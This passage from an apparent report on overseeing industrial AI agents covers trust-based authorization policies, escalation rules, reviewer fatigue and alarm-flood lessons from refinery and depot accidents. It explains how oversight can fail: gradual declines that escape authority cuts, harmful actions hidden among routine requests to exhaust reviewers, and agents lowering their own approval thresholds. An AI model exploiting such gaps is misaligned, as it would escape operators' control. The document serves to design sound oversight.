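Events also have to be recorded before the agent can take them into account. If a technician replaces a bearing on Monday night and enters the job on Friday, the agent relies on the old note for four days. Wear is harder to track because no document changes as a bearing slowly loses its surface, so it can be estimated only from time or running hours. A plant therefore needs a flag that stops the agent from using a note when its source changes, and a decay curve or age limit for the time between changes. Gholinejad's software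 has both kinds of check but does not yet connect them. The script at the start of a session checks for changed sources, while the review of a proposed change checks the age of the record.

There is little evidence on how much either kind of check helps. Gholinejad surveyed 367 instruction files for coding agents in popular public software projects but reports no measurement of the method's effect. Among files that named any file paths, the median share of paths that matched nothing in the project was 22%, or 9.5% under the strictest definition of a path. Such a mismatch is not always an error. Files that had gone without an update through more project changes did not have more mismatches, as they should have if mismatches simply accumulated as a project changed. This is a reason to doubt, at least in software, that the amount of change since a record's last update is a good guide to how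 much of the record is wrong.

### Authority that rises slowly and falls at once

An agent's results are also information that ages, and they can determine how much it may do without asking. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify one such rule in full, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), and measure how it behaves. At regular intervals, the policy combines three figures between 0 and 1 into a score:

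score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The edges at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six bands, one for each level of authority from 0 to 5. The paper doesn't specify what an agent may do at each level. In the pump plant, the agent might be allowed to make recommendations at level 2, order parts at level 3, and defer inspections at level 4.

The agent does not automatically get the level that matches its score. In each interval, the policy goes through these cases in order:

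1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, authority falls at once to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current band for three intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Suppose the pump agent has a trust of 0.80, a stability of 0.80 and a risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.60, which matches level 3, and it needs at least 0.70 three times in a row to reach level 4. The agent immediately loses its right to order parts if its score drops to 0.45 in one interval, but keeps that right if the score falls to 0.45 in three steps of 0.05, because no single step exceeds 0.10. It would keep the right even if the score kept falling by 0.05 at a time to 0.10, which matches level 0.

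Shihab and colleagues tested the TRAP policy on 100 simulated traces. Each trace has 100 intervals, with a stable period, a deterioration that starts at interval 40, and a recovery that starts at interval 60. They ran other policies on the same traces, including a symmetric one that needs three intervals in a row to lower authority as well as to raise it. When the deterioration was sudden, TRAP cut authority in the same interval, and the symmetric policy took two intervals longer. After the recovery started, TRAP took an average of 10.7 intervals to begin raising authority, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric policy. But more of TRAP's increases in that period came while trust was still below 0.60, an average of 56% compared with 48%.

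After seeing these results, the researchers spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted in how many of the 20 intervals before the recovery the agent had more authority than its current score justified.

| Deterioration spread over | TRAP | Symmetric policy | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
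| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

When deterioration was gradual, TRAP left the agent with excess authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with 0.8 when it was abrupt. When the decline was spread over 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP did not lower authority on any trace and did slightly worse than a policy that never changes anything. The figure in the last row is smaller because a slower decline takes longer to bring the score below the agent's level, so it does not indicate better protection.

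The symmetric policy lowered authority on at least 97 of the 100 traces, however slow the decline, because it compares the score with the edge of the band, not with the previous score. Shihab and colleagues suggest repairing TRAP by keeping the fast cut and adding a second trigger that lowers authority when the score stays below the current band, but they have not tested this.

The weights, band edges and margins are design values from an earlier paper, and nobody has calibrated them against an agent's results. With these values, perfect trust and stability with no risk give a score of 0.80, but an agent needs 0.85 to rise to level 5, so no agent can earn the top level. The researchers varied the 0.10 limit only in tests of abrupt deterioration, where 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave the same reaction and recovery times. They could not have found the problem with slow declines from those tests.

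The agent's level also depends on its history. In constructed examples from the team's earlier study, two agents with identical trust, stability and risk ended up at levels 0 and 3. An engineer who sees "level 3" on a screen therefore can't tell the agent's current condition from that alone.

These tests used only synthetic signals and no real agents. Shihab and colleagues measured excess authority against the policy's own score, not against any harm, so the figures do not predict damage in a plant. However, the failure under slow decline follows from the rule itself, so any agent under the same rule would keep its authority through a decline that has no sharp drop.

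### Trust thresholds proposed for telecom networks

A proposal for mobile networks has nearly the opposite weakness. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026) of Ericsson, which supplies such networks, covers cases where one supplier's agent uses another supplier's software tool, for example to get recommended antenna settings. If the second supplier finds that its tool has become unreliable and restricts it, the first supplier's agent currently has no standard way to find out. The proposal would let every supplier see the tool's status and let the network operator change the trust thresholds without a software upgrade.

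Each tool has a score from 0 to 100. It falls when the tool's recommendations drift from an approved baseline or contradict each other, when the tool reaches outside its permitted area, when network performance worsens after its changes, or when monitoring detects an anomaly. These are the main defaults:

| Setting | Default | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring threshold | Below 70 | The tool keeps its rights under closer monitoring |
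| Restriction threshold | Below 50, after at least 24 hours of closer monitoring | The tool may read but not change anything |
| Revocation threshold | Below 20, after at least 4 hours of restriction | The tool may do nothing |
| Recovery | At least 80, after 14 days without an anomaly | A monitored tool regains full trust |
| Review of past actions | 72 hours back | Staff see which changes the tool made |

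A restricted tool normally needs the network operator's approval to return to a higher trust level. Each repeated revocation doubles the observation period before the tool can regain trust, from 7 days to a maximum of 56.

Because the thresholds apply to the score itself, a slow decline triggers them as well as a fast one. But if a trusted tool's score drops from 100 to 10 in one event, the tool is only monitored more closely and can keep changing the network for at least 24 hours, unless the operator overrides the waiting time by changing the policy. The wait keeps a brief disturbance from shutting out a useful tool. A plant could probably accept this delay for an agent that orders parts, but probably not for one that changes set points.

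In this scheme, a tool's penalty for an anomaly fades exponentially at a rate the operator sets. The right rate depends on how soon a mistake becomes visible. Network measurements typically arrive every 15 seconds, so 14 clean days contain a great deal of evidence. But the pump agent's wrong deferral comes to light only when the bearing seizes in the third week. By then, the agent would have completed its 14 clean days, and the deferral would be too old for the 72-hour review of past actions. Both periods need to be longer than the time a mistake takes to show.

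Good standing, by contrast, does not fade in either scheme. A tool without penalties keeps a score of 100 even after a year without use, and TRAP holds an agent's level until a sharp drop or a rise. For an agent's record, as for a note about a bearing, some events matter more than age. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old results are weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Experience with parts orders is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle deferrals. A plant that lets authority grow with experience should therefore keep separate records for separate kinds of action.

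A low weight can keep a score from crossing a threshold. In the proposal's worked example, anomalies have a weight of 0.2, so they can remove at most 20 points. A tool with dozens of anomalies and no other penalty would still score 80 and have full trust. Sharma and colleagues describe their values as illustrative and suggest stricter ones for critical services, with monitoring below 85 and restriction below 70. They justify the defaults partly by a gap of at least 20 points between neighbouring thresholds, although 80 and 70 are only 10 apart. A plant that copied these numbers would be using values from a different industry, where nobody has yet tested them on a working network.

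### A drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

Trust scores and decay formulas also depend on measurements, and sensors can go wrong slowly. The Swedish research institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits, according to the Swedish trade outlet Elektroniktidningen. When a moisture sensor in the simulation gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models tested identified the fault, the simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the outlet that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or say how large the sensor error became, so its report doesn't show how hard the fault was to spot or whether the best current models would miss it.

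RISE is working on ways to label sensor data with what the sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such labels would help an agent recognise an impossible value, but a slowly drifting sensor can give reasonable values for a long time. To catch the drift, the agent also needs independent measurements for comparison, such as those from a second sensor or from sample boards weighed by hand.

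The kiln agents and TRAP both failed under slow change, but for different reasons. In the TRAP simulation, the score fell as it should, but no single drop was large enough to trigger the rule. In the kiln, the moisture readings were wrong. A trigger for low scores would fix TRAP but might never fire in the kiln, where the false readings could stay in the normal range. A second moisture sensor would help the kiln agents, but TRAP's inputs were already correct. A shorter half-life would not have saved the timber either, because each wrong reading was new and so had its full weight.

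Both failures could occur in the same plant. If the plant calculates an agent's trust from the same sensor that the agent relies on, a drifting sensor can keep trust high while the product deteriorates. The plant needs to base trust on separately measured results, such as the moisture of the finished boards or the condition of a removed bearing. Engineers can test for each failure before an agent goes live. In a simulator, they can add a small daily error to one sensor and record how much damage occurs before anyone gets an alarm. In a separate test, they can lower the agent's trust inputs in small steps and check at what score it is no longer allowed to act alone.

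## How escalation rules reach a person, and how much that person can check

When a gate stops an action and refers it to a person, it only passes the decision on. Someone who knows the equipment still has to see the case in time, with the right evidence and the power to say no. Whether that happens depends on the escalation rule and on how many other cases the same person gets that day.

### The parts of an escalation rule

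The rule for pump 14 has six parts, and each can fail on its own.

| Part | In the rule for pump 14 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deferral with confidence below the threshold | The agent is wrong but confident, so the gate asks nobody |
| Recipient | The maintenance engineer on the day shift, then the operations manager | The case arises on Friday evening, and the message waits until Monday |
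| Evidence | Vibration trend, the technician's dated note, no standby pump | The message leaves out that the last bearing in this pump failed early |
| Time allowed | Until noon on Thursday | The message arrives on Thursday at 11:45 |
| Authority | Approve or refuse the deferral | The engineer thinks the pump should stop now, but only the control room can stop it |
| Default | The inspection goes ahead on Friday | The planner has already given the technician another job |

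The best person to receive an escalation depends on the shift. At three in the morning, the control-room operator knows how the pump is running and whether the process can run without it, but may not be able to judge a bearing from a vibration trend. The on-call engineer can judge the bearing but has to wake up and log in first. A plant therefore needs a named person for each shift. If the message goes to "maintenance", everyone in the department can assume a colleague has answered.

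The deadline should be the last moment at which a refusal still helps. If technicians need half a day to prepare for Friday's inspection, an engineer's answer on Thursday evening is too late. The rule also needs a minimum time to reply, or the agent can raise a case 15 minutes before the deadline.

The evidence should include something the agent did not use, such as a reading from a handheld meter, because a drifting sensor that misled the agent will probably mislead the engineer too.

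### When waiting does harm

Whether "hold" is a cautious default when nobody replies depends on what the agent proposed and on how the software carries out the hold. Suppose the agent proposes deferring the inspection of pump 14, and the gate holds that proposal. If the original inspection stays on the technicians' list, the hold is safe. If the maintenance system marks the whole work order as "pending" and drops it from Friday's list, the inspection doesn't happen, and the hold has the same effect as the deferral.

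Now suppose the agent wants to order a €2,400 bearing, which is over the plant's €2,000 limit. The gate holds the order, nobody answers for ten days, and the bearing arrives ten days later than it could have. A plant can compare the two defaults in the same way as it compares acting and asking. If p is the probability that the action is wrong, C_e the cost of a wrong action, and D the cost of holding up a right one, the action should run on silence when

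p × C_e < (1 − p) × D

| Proposal | p | Expected cost if it runs | Expected cost if the gate holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer the inspection of pump 14 | 0.12 | 0.12 × €50,000 = €6,000 | 0.88 × €800 for a needless inspection = €704 |
| Order the bearing | 0.25 | 0.25 × €500 = €125 | 0.75 × €20,000 in lost production = €15,000 |

With these numbers, both the inspection and the order should go ahead if nobody answers, although the agent is less confident about the order. A single default for all of the agent's actions would be wrong for one of them. The plant can still cap what the agent may spend without a reply, to limit unapproved purchases during a holiday week.

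Waiting for a decision was dangerous at a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, on the morning of 20 September 2022. An operator outdoors saw a pipe shaking badly and radioed, "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in," asking for approval to isolate an emergency pressure-relief valve. Asking was reasonable, because isolating a relief valve is itself hazardous, but the unit kept running while the question was open. About 25 minutes after the call, a small connection broke off the pipe and naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, describes the exchange.

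The operator had authority on paper, since some of the refinery's procedures gave every qualified operator full authority to shut a unit down in unsafe conditions. Some staff told investigators that they had used such powers before. That morning, however, no operator appears to have invoked them explicitly, and the emergency shutdown came too late to prevent the leak. CSB describes stopping work as a last resort, because one employee has to contradict a group during a stressful event. An engineer who is allowed to refuse an agent's deferral is in a milder version of the same position, particularly if the operations manager wants the output and the engineer expects to be blamed for a needless stop. This makes the default more important, because it applies even if nobody is willing to object.

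### Fixed approvals and escalations that the agent starts

A plant can require a person's approval at a set step every time, however confident the agent is. Or it can require approval only in some cases, based on the agent's own assessment, such as when its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call the first a checkpoint and the second an escalation. The pump plant's 0.90 threshold is an escalation because the gate acts on a figure that the agent supplies.

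The difference matters most when the agent is wrong but highly confident. If it rates a bad deferral at 0.99, the confidence check lets the deferral through, but a rule that the engineer must approve every deferral for a pump with no standby would hold it for review. A fixed approval is also easier to audit because an auditor can look for a signature on each deferral, whereas checking an escalation rule means reviewing the cases the agent did not escalate. The drawback is that the engineer has to approve many sound deferrals and may stop reading them.

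Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that moved from a checkpoint design to escalation. Its system sorts incoming documents, summarises them and emails each to the responsible department. At first, an expert confirmed every email before it went out. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this step from the working system, and now only low-confidence items go to an expert. Safin and Balta don't give the error rates behind that decision, but they point out that every email goes to a person who can notice if it came to the wrong place. A wrongly deferred inspection has no such recipient, so a plant would need stronger evidence before making the same change.

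They also describe write staging, in which the agent writes a draft that takes effect only when someone releases it. For the pump agent, a staged deferral would leave Friday's inspection in the schedule until the engineer released the change. This would keep the "pending" work order from disappearing from the list.

### High-risk cases at high confidence

Escalation can depend on risk as well as confidence. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinical system that arranges language-model agents in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and whether the case should go higher. A single agent can propose an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it. The tier above accepted 85% of the cases from the first tier and 70% of those from the second.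 The system can also ask for a human clinician.

The agents' confidence was higher, not lower, in the cases that the system escalated to a person than in those it did not. The system rated most cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk.

Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the agents' confidence refers to their risk assessment, so an agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has a good reason to call a doctor. The pump agent's 0.88 is instead the probability that a deferral is right. A plant that copies the clinical trigger therefore has to check which kind of confidence its agent reports.

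With the pump agent's kind of confidence, the cost rule already sends a costly case to a person at 95% confidence. A fixed list of high-risk equipment does the same more simply. The clinical results only indirectly support a risk trigger, because they show when the system asked but do not show whether asking at high confidence improved decisions.

### A reviewer who misses errors

The cost rule so far assumed that the reviewer catches every wrong action. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly approves a share q of them. A review then costs C_r and still leaves an expected loss of p × q × C_e. Asking is cheaper than letting the action run when C_r + p × q × C_e is less than p × C_e, which is the same as

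p > C_r / ((1 − q) × C_e)

If the reviewer misses half the errors, the 0.2% deferral threshold becomes 0.4%. Here are the highest chances of error at which the agent should act alone for several values of q.

| Share of errors missed, q | Deferrals (error costs 500 reviews) | Parts orders (error costs 5 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1% | Never worth asking |
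| 0.9 | 2% | Never worth asking |

Used as a policy, the formula has a perverse result: the worse the reviewers are, the more the agent may do without them. Skipping a review that catches nothing does save money, but the formula compares only asking for a review with letting the action run. The plant can also cancel the action. For pump 14, with a 12% chance of error, a review with q = 0.5 costs €100 and leaves an expected loss of €3,000, while doing the inspection on Friday costs €800. If the plant can't improve the review, it should not defer the inspection.

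Changing q affects the total bill much more than it affects the threshold. In the earlier example, a site's detector flagged 90 wrong actions and 495 right ones a month, and the bill was €558,500 if every action was a deferral and the reviewers were perfect. If the reviewers miss half of the 90 wrong actions, another 45 wrong deferrals run and the bill rises by €2.25 million. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss therefore matters more than choosing between thresholds of 99.6% and 99.8%.

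The study by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of q for real people. Six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios, first deciding for themselves and then reviewing the system's assessment. The system got 8 of the 20 right on its own and 12 with the doctors' feedback. The feedback corrected 4 of the system's 12 errors and made none of its correct answers wrong, so about two thirds of the errors remained. At that rate, the deferral threshold would rise to 0.6%.

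Twelve errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and results from triage may not apply to maintenance. But the study suggests why q can be high even among experts. The doctors' own decisions were right only 52% of the time on average, so the hard cases were hard for them too. They agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system's recommendation was appropriate.

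A plant can measure q better than a hospital can in such cases, because it eventually learns whether the engineer's decision was right. A technician opens the housing and checks the bearing if the engineer refuses the deferral; otherwise, the plant sees whether the bearing lasts until the shutdown. When results take too long, the plant can add cases with known answers to the queue and count how many wrong proposals the engineer approves.

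### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Reviewing 585 escalations a month at ten minutes each also takes 97.5 hours, or about 60% of one person's working month. About 85% of those hours are spent on actions that were right. Sending all 10,000 actions to a person would take 1,667 hours, the work of about ten people. If the plant gives the job to one engineer who already has other duties, the engineer will have to cut back somewhere, and may well take less care over each answer.

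*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when a reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of questions rises. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. A gate then escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold.

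The gate could catch every dangerous action in these cases only by escalating nearly all the safe ones as well. Turan had counted letting through one action that should be blocked as being as bad as 50 false escalations, so with a perfect reviewer the policy that scored best was to escalate almost everything.

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with a formula for the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches:

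r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of cases the reviewer has had so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, gets 2 percentage points worse with each further case, and catches one dangerous action in five from the 65th case on. Turan tried every threshold with three capacities and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the gate had let them run or the reviewer had approved them.

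| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety was highest when the agent escalated fewer than all of its actions. The extra questions used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous actions later. Turan notes that an attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among routine requests.

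No human reviewers took part. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue formula, and that other researchers had already proposed the idea of a reviewer who tires. The slope, the 20% floor and the three capacities are assumptions, and one person decided which actions to label dangerous. When a language model labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes, the three agreed only moderately. The cautious one considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The figures of 64% and 72% therefore don't show how many cases a maintenance engineer can handle. They also count every dangerous action equally, although Turan rates some as ten times worse than others.

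Under the formula, an extra case reduces the reviewer's reliability only for the cases that come after it. If the reviewer took the riskiest cases first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not make safety worse, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five, and none are caught if the gate lets them run. Overload makes safety worse in this model because trivial cases come before serious ones. A coding agent waiting to run a command may not be able to hold it while the queue is reordered, but many maintenance decisions in a plant can wait a day. Sorting those by possible loss may help more than shortening the queue, although a real engineer who sees 60 cases waiting might still hurry through the first ten.

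### What control rooms know about overload

Alarms are requests for attention, and control rooms have had too many of them for decades. The main guides to managing them are Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Emerson, which sells control systems, says the guides' limit for the long-term average is 12 alarms an hour, and that such targets rest largely on the experience of the companies on the committees. The other benchmarks below come from CSB, except the one for when an alarm flood ends, which comes from Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) guidance.

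| Condition | Benchmark for one operator |
|---|---|
| Highest manageable average | 12 alarms an hour |
| An alarm flood begins | More than 10 in 10 minutes |
| The flood ends | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood (ISA-18.2) | Less than about 1%, measured over at least 30 days |
| Hard to cope with after an upset (EEMUA 191) | 20 to 100 in 10 minutes |
| Operator likely to abandon the alarm system (EEMUA 191) | More than 100 in 10 minutes |

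The EEMUA figures predate the fourth edition of the guide, *Alarm Systems* (November 2024). None of these numbers applies directly to escalations. Twelve alarms an hour is one every five minutes, but an engineer who needs ten minutes for each escalation can answer at most six an hour, with no time for anything else.

Average alarm rates can hide alarm floods, as they did at the Ohio refinery. Control room operators there struggled all day with the effects of the morning's leak. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console for that part of the refinery recorded 3,712 alarms, about 52 every ten minutes. CSB found that only two ten-minute periods between about 7 a.m. and the fire stayed below the flood level. The day before, the average had been 9.5 alarms an hour, which is within the benchmark, and most months of that year had met the ISA-18.2 targets. A month can include seven hours of alarm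 flood and still meet the 1% target, even if all seven fall in one operator's shift.

That evening, naphtha overflowed into a drum that normally holds only gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. The alarm had a high priority and its own colour, but an operator did not radio colleagues outside until 6:17, after 55 alarms had come in. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, later released naphtha onto the ground while draining the drum. The naphtha caught fire at 6:46, and both men died.

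An alarm for high flow into the drum might have helped operators find the source. It sounded more often than any other alarm in the 75 minutes before the fire, but investigators found no sign that anyone in the control room had acted on it. Six alarms accounted for almost half of the 765 activations in that time. The refinery could have prevented many of the repeats with standard settings, such as a short delay before an alarm sounds.

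CSB lists the alarm flood as one of five contributing causes, so we can't conclude from the fire that fewer alarms would have saved the two men. Another was that the refinery relied too heavily on people to prevent an overflow. An automatic control that closed the feed valve at a high level would have stopped the naphtha even if no one noticed an alarm, and the investigators asked for engineered controls of this kind in their first recommendation. They also asked for limits on both single floods and monthly averages. The refinery's new owner now tracks floods daily and reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and CSB has closed that recommendation.

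An agent's escalations could bunch up in the same way. The 585 a month average about 27 per working day, but a process upset disturbs vibration and temperature on many pumps at once. The agent's confidence would drop for all of them, and the gate would send dozens of questions in an hour when the control room is already busy with alarms. A plant can prevent this by capping escalations per hour. Above the cap, the agent makes no new deferrals, every inspection stays on schedule, and the gate combines repeated questions about the same pump into one.

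### Fewer questions and rare errors

But asking a person less often would let more wrong actions run, because nobody can catch a case they don't see. Even Turan's exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, and the detector in the earlier example already lets 10 wrong actions a month run without asking anyone.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on how much better people review when they have fewer cases. Suppose the site makes its detector stricter, and people get 300 escalations instead of 585, containing 70 of the month's wrong actions instead of 90. If the reviewers used to miss half, they caught 45. To match that, they now have to catch 45 of 70, which means missing no more than about 36%. If the lighter load doesn't improve their reviews by that much, the stricter detector makes the plant less safe, although it saves 47.5 hours of work.

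This comparison counts every wrong action as equally bad. The 20 that the site no longer reviews could include the one deferral that would have destroyed a pump with no standby. Random checks are a weak substitute for reviewing such cases. If people checked 1% of the actions that ran without approval in the original arrangement, they would do about 94 more reviews a month and find one of the 10 wrong actions about every ten months. A plant that wants to ask its engineers less often should start with repeated questions and mistakes that cost little, such as wrong parts orders, and keep mandatory approval for the few pumps whose failure it can't tolerate.

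## Who may set and change the values inside a plant

Removing a pump from the mandatory approval list takes a few seconds in the software. The right to make that edit could belong to the supplier, the integrator or IT department, operations, or an independent safety function. The agent's software could also learn some of the values from its own results.

### The case for and against each candidate

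The supplier has the most data. The pump plant would need almost a year and a half to collect the 1,496 error-free deferrals needed to support a 99.8% threshold. A supplier with 30 such customers would have that many deferrals in two and a half weeks, although it would still have to wait to see how they turned out. But a pooled record shows the agent's average performance, and the agent may do worse at a plant with unusual pumps or untidy notes. The supplier also doesn't know what an error costs at each site. Its default is therefore a useful starting value, provided that someone at the plant has to confirm or replace it before the agent acts alone.

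An integrator can see details in the configuration that the plant's own staff probably can't, such as whether the age of a technician's note is counted from the inspection or from the last time the agent read it. IT departments can restrict who edits a value, log every edit and restore an earlier version. These skills make them good custodians of the settings, but don't teach them how much a seized bearing costs the plant.

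In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, published in the magazine Inside Supply Management in August 2026, Panigrahi (2026) argues that the people who oversee a process should set and own its escalation threshold, with support from IT and the supplier. Companies usually leave the threshold to the supplier or the IT integration team. Suppliers want a product that works for many customers, and IT wants uptime and security. Neither knows what a false escalation costs on a particular line, or what a missed one risks. Panigrahi considers setting the threshold closer to setting a process tolerance than to configuring software.

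Panigrahi is co-founder and chief operating officer of Grid Raster, which sells spatial computing software to industrial companies. The article offers no evidence that plants do better when operations sets the thresholds. That arrangement would also suit suppliers, because a customer who chose the threshold would find it harder to blame the software. But Panigrahi's point about knowledge is sound, because people in operations are well placed to estimate what errors and reviews cost.

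Operations managers also have production targets. They answer for this week's downtime, while a bearing may fail next month at another department's expense. In the earlier example, a manager who counted only the cost of the bearing and the fitter's time arrived at a threshold of 98% instead of 99.8%, without any bad intent.

A safety engineer has no production target and can refuse a change that operations wants. But the maintenance engineer, not the safety engineer, has to answer needless questions from the agent and may start approving requests without reading them. Safety engineers are therefore better suited to setting prohibitions and outer limits than to everyday tuning.

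Software that learns the values could respond to new conditions faster than a yearly review, though in Brom's tests people still had to do a lot of labelling. It could also wrongly learn that a lower threshold is safe. If the pump agent lowered its own threshold and no failures occurred for two weeks, it could lower the threshold again before the first bearing seized.

van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, want learned improvements to go live only through controlled processes. They warn that continuous learning can gradually erode safety margins. Van Schalkwyk works for the software supplier XMPro, and the framework promotes digital twins (software models of equipment that stay in step with the real thing) as the solution. The warning holds without the product. A plant can let the software propose new values and cut its own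 authority at once, and still require a person to approve any increase.

### The division of work in the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) draw a line between the developer of an agent and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. These three bear most directly on thresholds and escalation:

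| Principle | The developer | The deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | Builds stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning | Decides at what point to intervene, in proportion to the severity of the anomaly |
| Legibility | Builds displays that make the agent's plans and steps understandable | Decides which decisions the system flags to users, and how serious they must be |
| Human oversight | Builds the means for the agent to pause and ask a person | Chooses the kinds of oversight and adjusts them to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action |

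This division fits the pump plant well because the supplier can build a gate that the agent cannot bypass, but only the plant's staff know which pumps have no standby.

Bengio and colleagues also ask developers to use data on an agent's performance to determine when approval requirements can be relaxed. A supplier could read this as permission to relax a customer's approval requirements after a year of good performance. A safer reading for a plant is that the supplier provides the data and the plant decides what to do with it. The companion report treats the deployer as a single party, so it doesn't specify whether the operations manager or the safety engineer should decide.

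### How plants control alarm settings

Plants already have procedures for dividing such decisions among their own staff. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the international standard that grew out of it, require a plant to examine each proposed alarm. The plant starts with general rules on what qualifies as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who may change a setting. A team, typically with members from operations, process engineering and control engineering, then takes the alarms one by one:

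1. The team justifies the alarm by naming the abnormal condition and the action the operator has to take. If there is nothing for the operator to do, it should not be an alarm.
2. It assigns a priority based on how bad the consequences are and how much time the operator has.
3. It chooses a limit that leaves enough time for the action.
4. It records the limit, the cause, the consequence, the action and the priority in a master database. Later checks compare this record with the values in the control system.

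After that, any change to the alarm goes through management of change, the formal procedure by which a plant reviews, approves and records a technical change before making it.

An alarm limit can become wrong even if nobody changes it. IChemE guidance on storage tanks says alarm levels have to allow for the pumping rate and the operators' response time. Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to stop the flow into a tank. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the alarm has to sound while the tank still has room for 183 cubic metres. At 900 cubic metres an hour, the tank must have room for 300. If the pumping rate rises to 900 and the alarm level stays the same, the operator has only about 12 minutes.

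A plant can apply the same four steps to an escalation rule. For pump 14, the action is to approve or refuse the deferral, the consequence of a mistake is a loss of €50,000, and the time allowed ends at noon on Thursday. A message telling the engineer that the agent has already ordered a part would fail the first step, because the engineer would have nothing to decide.

The database entry for an agent also needs to include the model version because, unlike a tank level of 12 metres, a confidence of 99.8% may mean something different after a software upgrade.

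### Alarm settings and a missing padlock at Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, petrol overflowed from a storage tank on 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in the UK.

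Tank 912 had a gauge that sent petrol level readings to the control room and sounded alarms at three heights. Supervisors set the lowest, the "user high" alarm, themselves. A separate high-level switch, above all three, was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck at a reading below all the alarms, so none could sound. The switch did not work either. Petrol had begun to overflow by 5:37, and the explosion came just after 6:01.

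All control-room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels. The investigators criticised this but found no indication that it contributed to the accident. Because the gauge was stuck, stricter access rights would not have made the alarms sound.

The eight supervisors at Buncefield each used the alarm levels in their own way. Sometimes they let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm and, when storage space was short, past "high-high". The written procedures did not say when this was acceptable or what extra precautions it required. The site was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days, and supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with a lot of overtime. Operations controlled the alarms, but there were no agreed limits or independent check, so what an alarm meant depended on who was on shift.

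The switch failed because of a misunderstanding about a padlock. TAV Engineering had designed the switch with a lever for testing it. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, so a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV did not make this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, which fitted the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they left it off, and nobody on the depot's staff knew that it mattered. After tests, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

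The depot's safety report required management of change when staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried it out for this switch. According to the regulators, the process would typically have included an engineering assessment and a review of the changes needed to procedures such as testing. Asking how to test the new switch could have revealed what the padlock was for, if TAV had explained it properly. The courts convicted five companies, including those that ran the site, made the switch and fitted it. Their fines and costs came to almost £10 million, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's web page *Buncefield response*.

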